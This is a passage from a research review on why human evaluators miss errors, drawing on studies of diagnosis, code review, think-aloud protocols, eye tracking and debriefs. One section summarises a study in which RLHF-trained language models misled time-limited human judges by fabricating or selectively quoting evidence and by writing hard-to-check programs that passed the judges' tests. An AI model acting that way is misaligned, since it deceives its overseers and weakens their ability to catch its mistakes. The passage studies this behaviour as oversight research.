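Many studies only record how long people take, and these can link errors to either longer or shorter times. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* timed 117 internal medicine residents and found that they reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones, in 115 seconds against 129. (The study had also tried to induce availability bias by the Erasmus method and found no significant effect, which is another reason for caution about the Erasmus experiment.) This doesn't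 show that hurrying improves diagnosis, because difficult cases both take longer and produce more mistakes.

By contrast, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found that slower judgments were more accurate when people assessed content that might be AI-generated disinformation. Judgments that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about whether the content was true 74.1% of the time, against 67.3% for faster ones, and right about whether an AI had produced it 56.4% of the time, against 47.8%. The comparison is descriptive, and the researchers call the effect exploratory. People who took longer may have cared more about the task, in which case making others wait would not make them as accurate.

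Varying the length of an answer does not isolate the effect of reading time. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions and asked participants to judge whether the answers were correct. Longer answers took longer to read, so any effect of length could come from the amount of information, the time spent on it, or fatigue. The paper suggests limiting the time per answer or logging how long people look at it. Combining each length with two or more time limits would better separate the effects of length and time, because participants would sometimes have too little time for a long answer and sometimes plenty.

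Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons, said they could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not understand. They also said that when time ran short, they gave up their habit of accepting only small pieces they could review. An extra hour would help them review the output, but it would probably do little to make up for not understanding the field.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

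*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. It compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks. People judged the models' answers under a time limit, but the experiment did not vary the limit.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different rewards, one from a model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and the other from a model of chatbot users' general preferences. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution to a contest-style problem, and the reward depended on passing the problem's two simplest tests. The researchers had noticed in a pilot that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on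 average.

The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers in the reading task, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience to judge programs. They had dropped candidates who did badly or carelessly in training. Evaluators in the reading task had 3 minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. Those judging programs had 10 minutes to decide whether each one was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

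The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, so it measures missed errors. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
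| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Misses rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points in the two reading setups and by 18.3 points on programs, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first reading setup, evaluators' error rate across all outputs rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had tried less hard after RLHF. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes both before and after. On programs, they averaged 558 seconds after RLHF and 540 before, and they wrote slightly more tests after it. Reduced effort is therefore an unlikely explanation. The time limits were also tight, because people who spent about nine of their ten minutes on a program might well have used more. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which most adults would need around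 a quarter of an hour to read, so in three minutes evaluators could only search for the relevant part.

More time seems likely to expose some of what made the outputs convincing. After RLHF, the model invented evidence or quoted it selectively, which an evaluator with time to read the passage could notice. Its programs were less modular and had more complex control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. But evaluators might miss subtle fallacies in the model's arguments no matter how often they reread them.

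Under the 10-minute limit, evaluators caught 70.4% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 52.1% after it. Suppose they would catch 90% of the original wrong programs with unlimited time, so that L on the detection curve is 0.9. If training only made errors slower to find, L would stay at 0.9 and b would fall, and evaluators would catch 83% of the new wrong programs in 30 minutes. If training instead put some errors out of reach, b would stay the same and L would fall, and they would catch only 66%. Both possibilities match the 10-minute results exactly. Because every evaluator worked under the limit, the study cannot distinguish between them or show how many more errors evaluators would have caught with more time.

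Some indirect evidence suggests that people could find the correct answers. The official answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. However, those groups were answering the questions themselves, without reading a fluent argument for the wrong option.

Pay probably affected the verdicts too, although it did not differ between conditions. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator claimed 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. "Unsure" earned $2, and a wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at 100%. If an evaluator thinks a verdict has probability q of being right, the expected pay is 1 + 8q dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2q for claiming 75%. Certainty pays more whenever q is above one sixth, so an evaluator who cared only about money would always claim it. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure"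 answers and warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. They counted "unsure" as rejecting the output, so paying more for it would probably have lowered the miss rate even if evaluators found no more errors.

The origin of the misleading answers is also in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way can earn a higher reward only by sounding more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage in one of the reading setups, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen and colleagues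 replied that limited information was part of the design, since judges in earlier work had not seen whole passages either.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so the critique does not overturn the finding that evaluators given three minutes accepted those answers. They also found that the training setup cut off the problem statement for about a third of the programming tasks and limited the length of solutions. They suspect that the length limit encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

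### The same defect in the first file or the last

Experimenters can also keep the time fixed and change where in the work people are likely to spend it. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, noted that review tools list changed files alphabetically. In 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source Java projects, they found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after they controlled for the size of each file's change, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests.

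That pattern could arise because later files contain fewer problems, so the researchers ran an experiment. They wrote a change with five files of similar length and put a different defect in each of two files. One was a corner case, in which the code left out level 2 from a discount that the documentation promised to customers at levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break", an instruction that stops one branch of a program from running on into the next, so UK customers were charged the wrong shipping rate. By renaming the files, the researchers put one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and they swapped the two for a random group of the 106 participants. No participant knew about the defects or the purpose of the study.

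| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The corner-case defect was the same in both positions, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group knew more about discounts or Java. Moving the defect from the first file to the last raised misses from 39% to 64%, so about four in ten of the people who missed it in the last file would have caught it in the first. A lack of knowledge cannot explain those misses. The experiment does not show why 39% missed the defect even in the first file.

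Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The shorter time fits inattention, but tired reviewers also reason less well, and the corner case required them to compare the documentation with the code. The missing break is a familiar pattern that a reviewer can spot without understanding the rest of the program. Fregnan and colleagues therefore suggest that position may matter more for defects that take more mental effort. The results don't establish this. The 9-point drop for the missing break was not statistically significant, but with groups of this size it is also not reliably different from the 25-point drop for the corner case. Comparing several defects of each kind would be a better test.

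Most participants (73% for the corner case) denied that position had affected whether they found the defects, which is a reason for caution about evaluators' own explanations.

### Comments that draw attention to one kind of bug

Reviewers often see earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether this steers their attention. They expected a comment about one kind of bug to help reviewers find more bugs of that kind but make them overlook others, because of the availability bias that the Erasmus researchers studied.

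In one experiment, researchers gave each of 85 developers one of two code changes to review. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. A randomly chosen half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then counted who found the other similar bug and who found the different one.

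In the first change, the comment was about a *null* argument, a missing value that crashes the program when a method tries to use it. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the caller to supply a proper value. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers commonly look for.

| Comment about | Found the matching bug, with comment | Without | Found the different bug, with comment | Without |
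|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null argument | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about null arguments raised detection of the other null-argument bug from 12% to 62%. The comment about a corner case made no significant difference, presumably because reviewers were already looking for corner cases. If so, pointing reviewers to a kind of bug helps only to the extent that they would otherwise have ignored it.

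Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and do not distract. Their evidence that comments remind reviewers is much stronger than their evidence that comments do not distract them. Among reviewers who saw the comment about null arguments, 67% found the bug of a different type, compared with 82% of those who did not see the comment. The groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 40 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

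Even the large effect may not come from attention alone. Some reviewers who missed the null argument said they generally don't check for such bugs and assume the method will receive a valid value. They may have noticed that the value could be missing but considered it the caller's job to prevent that. Reviewers who saw an earlier comment about the same problem would learn that it counts as a bug in this project, which would lower their reporting threshold. Including a third method as a clean item, with calling code that visibly rules out a null value, would help separate the two explanations.

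## Recording the evaluation as it happens

Experimenters can vary evaluators' time and attention to learn how many misses a longer or better-directed look prevents. To learn what a particular evaluator was doing when they missed an error, experimenters need a record of the evaluation. Two common ways to get one are to ask evaluators to think aloud and to track their eye movements.

### Thinking aloud

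A *think-aloud protocol* is a record of what people say when asked to voice their thoughts while they work. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the method its theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), where they proposed that people can report whatever is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to at that moment. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can say "315", the product of 7 and 45, because they have to hold that number while they work out the rest. Someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls the answer and has no steps to report.

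People who say their thoughts aloud don't attend to anything new, although finding the words may slow them down. But to explain why they did something, they usually have to work out a reason, which changes what they think about next. Asking them to report only certain thoughts also interferes with their thinking, because they have to keep checking whether each thought qualifies.

Asking evaluators to explain their reasoning or report problems as they work can prevent the miss that the experiment is meant to explain. An evaluator who has to explain why the "/safedir" test is safe may discover that it isn't. Asking evaluators to mention every security problem they notice gives them the same hint that removed about half of the misses in the 2022 checklist experiment.

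The usual procedure avoids both problems:

1. The experimenter asks the evaluator to concentrate on the work and say whatever they are thinking, without explaining it to anyone.
2. The evaluator practises on something unrelated. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, suggest multiplying 24 by 36, which produces fragments such as "carry the 2" and "let's see". They recommend practice because people, especially students, tend to assume that they should explain themselves.
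3. If the evaluator falls silent, the experimenter gives a short, neutral reminder. *A Web-Based Interactive Tool to Reduce Childhood Obesity Risk*, a study that tested a website on children, recommends "keep on talking". "What do you think of that line?" would direct the evaluator to the line.

### Turning a recording into a cause

Experimenters who planted an error can decide in advance what to listen for when the evaluator reaches it. The invented remarks in this table concern the symbolic-link flaw in the file-access check.

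| What the record contains | Example | Cause it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator never reached the passage | The session ends before the test appears on the screen | Inattention |
| Read it without comment | "Starts with safedir, open it", then the next line | Inattention, though other causes are possible |
| Voiced a doubt and dropped it | "Could a link get round that? Nobody would bother." | High reporting threshold |
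| Stated the fact but drew the wrong conclusion | "abspath doesn't follow links, so a link can't get you out." | Limited reasoning |
| Said that the fact was unknown | "No idea what abspath does with links." | Missing knowledge |

The evaluator in the fourth row is right about abspath but forgets that the operating system follows the link when the program opens the file.

Coders can't tell from an audio recording alone that an evaluator never reached a passage, so they also need a screen recording. A doubt that an evaluator voices and then drops points to the reporting threshold only if it identifies the flaw, because an evaluator who says "something's odd here" and moves on may not have worked out what is wrong. An evaluator who confidently says "abspath sorts out the links" holds a false belief. The table leaves out false beliefs, which also count as missing knowledge.

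The remarks in the last row come only from evaluators who suspect that links matter. Someone who has never heard of symbolic links will read the line without comment, so counting those remarks will understate how many evaluators did not know the fact.

Coders who know that an evaluator missed the error may hear mistakes throughout the recording. In research on diagnosis, judges found more biases in a doctor's reasoning when the outcome suggested an error. Coders should therefore classify all the recordings, including those of evaluators who found the error, before learning what each evaluator reported.

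### Measuring agreement between coders

A coding scheme is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. The simplest measure is the share of recordings that two coders classify alike, but coders who guess will also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

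A high percentage of agreement between coders means less when the remark they are listening for is rare. Suppose two coders listen to 100 recordings and note whether the evaluator said that the fact was unknown. Each hears this in 10 recordings, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 90 recordings, the 5 where both heard it and the 85 where neither did. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had heard the remark in 50 recordings and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

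In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) found that kappa was lower when coders had to interpret more. They recorded people answering trick questions, such as what place you are in after you pass the runner in second place (the answer is second). Three raters judged each recording, and kappa was 0.82 for whether the person mentioned having seen the questions before, 0.59 for whether they reconsidered their first answer, and 0.43 for whether they gave a reason for or against any answer. In the coding scheme for the file-access check, "said that the fact was unknown" should likewise be easier to apply consistently than "drew the wrong conclusion".

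Transcribing and coding take a lot of work, so researchers often check agreement between coders on a small sample. *Beyond retrofitting*, a study of a reading test, reports that two coders agreed 81.4% of the time, but the second coder coded only four recordings.

### Whether talking changes the result

If speaking makes people better or worse at finding errors, a recording of them thinking aloud captures a different activity from silent review. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies that tested whether thinking aloud changes performance on many kinds of task. Plain thinking aloud had no detectable effect (r = −0.03), but asking people to explain or describe their thinking improved performance. All the methods tended to make people slower.

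Talking slows evaluators down, which could distort a study of misses even if it doesn't affect accuracy. Evaluators who talk will get through less of the work before a time limit, so more of them will never reach the error. The recordings will then make inattention seem a more common cause of misses than it is when evaluators work silently.

There are also exceptions to the average effect of roughly zero. Fox and Charness (2010) found that older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on a test in which people complete visual patterns. Younger adults gained nothing, and the older adults did no better on three other tasks. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes experiments in which thinking aloud hindered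 people on puzzles that depend on a sudden insight, perhaps because talking kept their attention on the obvious features of the problem. Other studies have not always found this effect.

Spotting a flaw in a security check may well resemble solving an insight problem, since the reviewer has to stop asking whether the code works and ask how somebody might abuse it. Byrd and colleagues tested people on trick questions, which also require abandoning an obvious answer. They randomly assigned 99 people to answer aloud or silently and detected no difference in their scores. This is some reassurance that speaking aloud doesn't change performance, but each question was only a sentence long, so the result may not hold for longer material such as code.

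Experimenters can check whether thinking aloud changes how often reviewers catch an error by having a randomly chosen group work in silence. The comparison needs many people, because with 50 in each group and a detection rate of about 40%, the margin of error on the difference is plus or minus 19 percentage points.

### What 14 people said about their clinical answers

In *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, Surry, Torre and colleagues (2018) used verbal reports to look for the causes of wrong answers. Three medical students, five residents and six senior physicians each answered 15 multiple-choice questions about patients, with two minutes per question. To avoid disturbing their thinking, the researchers let them work in silence and asked them to recount their thoughts after each block of five questions. Participants may therefore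 have been describing thoughts from up to ten minutes earlier, so the reports are less direct than those Ericsson and Simon recommend.

The 14 people gave 210 answers, of which 64 were wrong. Three physicians read the 205 pages of transcripts and agreed on 13 recurring themes, including gaps in knowledge that people voiced and biases such as the availability bias that the Erasmus experiment studied. The rows below overlap because one answer could show several themes.

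| What the person's account contained | Wrong answers (64) | Right answers (146) |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in knowledge or a false statement | 54 (84%) | 61 (42%) |
| Information in the question missed or misread | 4 (6%) | 17 (12%) |
| A guess or marked uncertainty | 23 (36%) | 11 (8%) |
| At least one of eight biases | 55 (86%) | 69 (47%) |

If the researchers had transcribed only the wrong answers, missing knowledge would have seemed to explain almost all of them. But participants also mentioned a gap in their knowledge in 42% of the answers they got right. Of the 115 answers where they mentioned a gap, 47% were wrong, compared with 11% of the other 95. Some participants got the right answer despite a gap because they knew enough to rule out the other options. Likewise, a reviewer who says "I don't know this library" and then misses a bug may have missed it for some other reason.

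The second row shows a different limit of verbal reports, which is that people can't mention what they haven't noticed. One participant realized only while recounting a case that the patient was already taking the drug pentamidine. The participant said, "I didn't even notice that," and would have changed their answer had they noticed it earlier. The researchers could record this oversight because the participant had looked at the question again. Oversights that nobody noticed on the second look would not have been recorded, so 6% is probably too low.

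Surry and colleagues tested whether wrong answers became more likely as the number of themes in an account rose. Each additional bias multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.7, and this estimate was statistically reliable. Each additional flaw in understanding, a category that combined knowledge gaps with misreadings and misapplied rules, multiplied the odds by about 1.6, but the plausible range ran from just under 1 to 2.7. These results don't show that biases matter more than knowledge, because the two estimates are close and, as Surry and colleagues point out, people may keep quiet about what they don't know. That would make a verbal report "specific" but perhaps not "sensitive" to missing knowledge, meaning that a gap someone mentions is probably real, but not mentioning one is weak evidence that there is none.

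The labels also depend on the coders' theory. One participant chose an older treatment for Paget's disease, a bone disorder, and explained that they had not treated it for about ten years. The researchers give this as an example of availability bias. Someone looking for missing knowledge would have labeled the same explanation a knowledge gap and recommended a refresher course.

### Where radiologists look

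Eye tracking records where people look without requiring them to talk. A camera follows the pupil, and software works out where on the screen the person is looking. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of the gaze, so the record shows which parts of an image or text a person could have examined closely.

Kundel and colleagues used eye-tracking recordings to sort missed lung nodules into search, recognition and decision errors. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes their rule. A miss was a search error if the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. It was a recognition error if the gaze rested within that distance for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it rested there longer.

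The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects to the single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. A radiologist might identify a large, dense nodule in 300 milliseconds but need two seconds for a faint one. A 700-millisecond look would be long enough to recognize the first but not the second, yet both misses count as decision errors under the rule.

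Deciding whether someone looked at something also requires an assumption about how wide an area a person takes in without moving their eyes. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* notes that studies of flat images have assumed a circle 5 degrees across. For a study of CT scans, which consist of many images stacked in depth, the researchers chose 2.5 degrees, partly because less experienced readers may take in less at a glance. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so more of the missed nodules will count as never seen.

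The proportions of the three errors also vary with the task and with how people read the scans. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were the most common kind on chest X-rays but relatively rare in a study of chest CT. On a simulated flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that search errors made up 60% of the misses of "scanners", who look around each image before moving to the next, and 30% of those of "drillers", who keep their eyes on one region while they scroll through the depth of the scan. We therefore shouldn't expect the proportions from chest X-rays to hold for code reviewers.

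The observation that people look at things they fail to report has held up better. In one study that the same review covers, readers looked at 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second, while they usually passed over a healthy area in less. Something about the missed nodules seems to have held their gaze. When researchers showed readers where they had lingered and let them look at the image again, performance improved by 16%. Some of the gain may come from the second look itself, as with any hint.

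### Residents who looked at the evidence and still got it wrong

Reading a text takes longer than looking at a nodule, and the evidence against a wrong conclusion may be in several places. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, tracked the eyes of 19 residents as they read 12 written cases. Each case came with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague. Half of the suggestions were right and half plausible but wrong. The resident had to agree or give a better diagnosis, which is close to evaluating someone else's work.

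Two physicians had marked in advance the phrases that supported only the correct diagnosis. For a woman with abdominal pain, for example, the choice was between appendicitis and a twisted ovary. The residents reached the correct diagnosis in 57% of cases with a correct suggestion and 20% of cases with a wrong one.

| Suggestion | Resident's diagnosis | Cases | Seconds on phrases supporting the right diagnosis | Seconds on the whole case |
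|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 4.0 | 69 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 3.9 | 68 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 6.3 | 86 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 3.9 | 71 |

Residents who gave a wrong answer spent as long on the decisive phrases as those who correctly agreed with a right suggestion, although Staal and colleagues had expected residents to look longest at the evidence for whatever diagnosis they chose. Simply overlooking the evidence therefore does not explain most of the errors. Only the residents who overturned a wrong suggestion looked at the decisive phrases for longer. Confidence averaged 64% to 67% in all four groups, so it did not indicate who was wrong.

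The longer look may have led those residents to the right diagnosis, or they may have known more about the disease and gone back to the phrases because they knew they were important. Staal and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because experts in other studies also spent more time on the parts of an image that mattered. The Erasmus experiment on distinguishing findings also supports that explanation. But nobody assigned the residents to look longer, and the 6.3 seconds is an average over only 22 cases that varied widely. An experimenter could test the first explanation by highlighting the decisive phrases for a random half of the residents. If the highlighting didn't help, the residents who looked longer probably succeeded because of what they knew.

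### Tracking the eyes of people who review code and answers

The radiology rule doesn't transfer directly to code or prose. On a screen 60 centimetres away, with lines half a centimetre apart, a circle with a radius of 2.8 degrees covers about a dozen lines. The whole file-access function would fit inside it, so a reviewer who looked only at the line that opens the file would seem to have examined the "/safedir" test too. Staal and colleagues used large type and double spacing, but still accepted errors of up to 4 degrees when they set up the tracker. Finding out whether a reviewer read a particular line requires widely spaced lines and a more exact tracker.

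The 600-millisecond limit would also have to change. In reading, the eye typically rests on a word for about a quarter of a second, so a person who merely reads a line of code from end to end exceeds the limit. The four matched versions of the file-access check would provide a better standard, the time other people spend on the same line when nothing is wrong with it. If the evaluators who missed the link flaw spent no longer on the test than those who saw the version with neither flaw, the flaw probably did not register with them. If they spent noticeably longer, they may have sensed a problem and dismissed it.

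Some errors involve more than one part of a text. A reader must connect "every evening" in the second sentence with "morning tablet" in the last to detect the contradiction about the simvastatin tablet. The gaze record can show that a reader saw both phrases, and perhaps that they looked back from one to the other, but a reader who remembers the second sentence can connect them without looking back.

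An eye tracker would still improve on the records that code-review researchers often rely on. Fregnan and colleagues measured how long a file was on the screen, but this doesn't show whether the reviewer was reading it, scrolling through it or doing something else.

### What a silence or a long look can mean

Most evaluators who miss an error will probably say nothing about it, and silence is the hardest record to interpret. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that people will be silent when a task is so well practised that they have no intermediate thoughts to voice, and also when it is so hard that they have no capacity left to speak. An evaluator who reads the "/safedir" test in silence may have skimmed it, may know nothing about links and so see nothing to remark on, may have recognized a familiar kind of check and approved it automatically, or may be trying to work out where a link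 would lead.

Recording speech and gaze together rules out some explanations for a missed error. In *Combining concurrent think-aloud protocols and eye-tracking observations*, Elling, Lentz and de Jong (2012) recorded both from 60 people who were looking for information on websites. The participants had agreed to think aloud but were silent 27% of the time, and during most silences their eyes were scanning the page. The researchers could see people run into obstacles that they never mentioned. Speech mainly added doubts, judgments and frustration, which gaze records don't contain. An earlier, smaller study of experienced, highly educated people found that at least 77% of what they said was already plain from their eye movements.

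For an evaluator who missed the link flaw, the two records together leave these possibilities:

| Gaze on the test | Speech | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Silent | Inattention |
| Shorter than usual for such a line | Silent | Skimming, or automatic approval of a familiar pattern |
| Longer than usual | Silent | Missing knowledge, limited reasoning or an unspoken doubt |
| Longer than usual | Names the flaw and dismisses it | High reporting threshold |

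The method is weakest in the third row. A person who doesn't know what abspath does with links may stare at the line trying to understand it, and a person who does know may stare at it without seeing the consequence. Their eye movements look the same, but the first person needs a fact and the second needs help with an inference. People can also look for a long time without noticing a problem, as the students who fell for the Moses illusion did.

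People who review AI output often leave other evidence of what they checked. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators could run each program on inputs they chose, and those inputs reveal what they were looking for. An evaluator who tries the path "/safedir_private/salaries.txt" has thought of the name flaw, and one who creates a link inside "/safedir" has thought of the link flaw. Someone who tries only an ordinary file and a missing one was probably checking whether the function works, not whether it is safe. For a long written answer, a log of web searches can provide similar evidence. A reader who searches for "simvastatin grapefruit" and still accepts the advice did not overlook the sentence.

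Experimenters can test their coding by giving help after the recorded review. For example, they can tell evaluators who missed the link flaw that abspath does not follow links. If the coding was right, most of those who had said they did not know this should now find the flaw, while those who had stated the fact but drawn the wrong conclusion should do little better than before. Telling evaluators the fact also prompts them to think about links, so a random half of those who had read the line in silence should get only a reminder to consider links. If the fact helps many more of them than the reminder does, many of the silent evaluators missed the flaw because they did not know the fact.

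## Asking evaluators afterwards

Asking evaluators about a miss after they finish takes much less work than recording the evaluation, which requires equipment and many hours of coding. The questions experimenters ask after the task make up a *debrief*. The answers can reveal things that a recording does not, such as a doubt the evaluator never voiced. But evaluators who have just learned of an error have to explain something they were unaware of while they worked, and the person who infers a cause from their explanation usually knows the outcome too.

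### Who names the cause, and what they already know

Researchers use five main formats:

| Format | How it produces a cause | What the evaluator knows when answering | What the coder knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question after the task | A coder sorts the answers into categories | Usually not that they missed anything | Which errors the evaluator missed |
| Interview after the answer is shown | The evaluator names the cause | What the error was and where | The same |
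| Replay of a recording | The evaluator recounts their thoughts at each point, and a coder interprets them | What they did, and sometimes the error | What the evaluator did and missed |
| Written justification | The evaluator defends the verdict, and a coder infers what went wrong | Only the work and their own verdict | The right answer |
| Expert case review | Specialists reconstruct the error from records and sometimes interviews | The outcome, if anyone interviews them | The outcome |

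Suppose an evaluator has approved the file-access check with the symbolic-link flaw. In a written justification, they might say that the path is safe because it has to start with "/safedir". A coder could infer either that they did not know about links or that they did not think of them. In an interview after seeing the flaw, they might say, "I should have read that line more carefully," which is a judgment about how they ought to have worked. In a replay, they might watch themselves scroll past the line in two seconds and conclude that they skimmed it, but any other viewer would conclude the same.

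Interviews of this kind produced the odd result in the 2021 input-validation experiment, where people blamed inattention for missing a flaw even though a warning had rarely helped them find it. Written justifications avoid this problem if evaluators write them before anyone reveals the answer. But having to justify every verdict may make evaluators examine later items more carefully, just as people who explain themselves while thinking aloud often perform better. Experimenters can measure this effect by asking only a random half of the evaluators for justifications.

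### Explanations of 304 wrong diagnoses

In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked 88 students in Munich to diagnose eight fictional patients who were short of breath. Each case had 12 screens of information, including the patient's history and ten tests such as a chest X-ray. Students opened whichever screens they wanted, and the software recorded which ones and for how long. After each case they gave a diagnosis and explained it in writing, without learning whether it was right. They got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong.

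One of the researchers then read the explanations and assigned each error to one category:

| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Inadequate skills, such as reading an X-ray | 75 |
| Inadequate knowledge | 49 |
| Unaware of relevant aspects of the case | 47 |
| Inappropriate conclusion | 35 |
| Mistook one disease for another | 30 |
| Did not consider other diagnoses (*premature closure*) | 29 |
| Gave a finding too much or too little weight | 28 |
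| Found no diagnosis | 9 |

(The printed counts add up to 302.)

Some explanations are strong evidence of missing knowledge. One student who missed a case of tuberculosis reported the result of a stained blood culture and added that they could not remember which germ the stain indicates. Other explanations are harder to interpret. A student who missed a collapsed lung wrote that there was "no hint" of one. Braun and colleagues count this as inadequate skills, but the student may have been unable to recognize a collapsed lung on an X-ray or may have only glanced at the image. The researchers merged errors of perception with errors of skill, so the largest category in the table probably mixes missing knowledge with inattention.

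The record of opened screens shows when a student never saw the decisive evidence, which happened in about a third of the wrong diagnoses. For example, students often skipped the lung function test that would have revealed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. But the record doesn't show why they skipped it. They may not have known that the test was needed, realized that it mattered for this patient, or considered the disease. The researchers used the students' written explanations to choose among these possibilities, but a student who skips a test for lack of knowledge has no reason to mention it.

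A second coder read 11% of the explanations and agreed closely with the main coder (kappa 0.86). This shows that two people can apply the scheme consistently, but the scheme could still sort some errors wrongly. The main coder had also written the cases, so knew the right answer to each and what it demanded. The students had taken a test of relevant knowledge before they began, and comparing its results with the 49 errors in the knowledge category would have been an independent check.

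The mix of causes also depended on the case. Gaps in knowledge or skills were the most common cause for tuberculosis and the collapsed lung, while students who missed an inflamed heart muscle more often mistook it for another disease or were unaware of something relevant. A different set of eight cases could have produced quite different overall shares.

### Assigning one cause to each error

Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, used nearly the same method with 24 physicians who did not specialize in hormone disorders. The researchers chose the five cases that had caused the most errors in a pilot, and the physicians did not know that all five involved hormone disorders. They got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. Two coders read every explanation and assigned each error the one cause they judged to have ultimately produced it. The coders' agreement,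 measured by kappa, was 0.79.

The screen record helped the coders distinguish two errors on the same case, a patient whose high blood pressure was caused by overactive adrenal glands. One physician looked at the laboratory results and reported ordinary high blood pressure "without evidence of an endocrine cause", which the coders classed as lack of knowledge. Another diagnosed migraine without opening any laboratory results or images, which the coders classed as premature closure. The distinction is reasonable, but the second physician may also have lacked the knowledge to see that those results were worth opening.

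Another problem is that the coders could assign only one cause to each error. In the hardest case, a lung tumour was causing a hormone disorder, and several physicians overlooked the tumour on the chest X-ray. Yet the coders attributed only one of the 52 errors to a lack of diagnostic skills, and that one involved a heart tracing in a different case. They classed half of the 16 errors on the tumour case as mistaking one disease for another. That label describes the wrong answer accurately, but a teacher can't use it to decide whether to offer more practice with X-rays. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that errors often have several causes and that one can lead to another.

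Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing a task into smaller decisions. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* (Tausendfreund, Braun and Schmidmaier, 2022) reports a study in which 19 students and 23 physicians chose and justified treatments for patients with weak bones. The researchers classified errors in individual decisions, so a single case could contain several. They attributed 38% of the students' errors and 35% of the physicians' to faulty knowledge.

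However, the category is broader than its name, because it could include participants who left the basic medication out of a prescription only because they forgot it. Everyone had just watched a 20-minute video on the treatment rules and received a booklet of the main facts, so a reminder might have been enough for some of them. In those cases, the cause was closer to inattention than to missing knowledge.

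### Expert reviews of real errors

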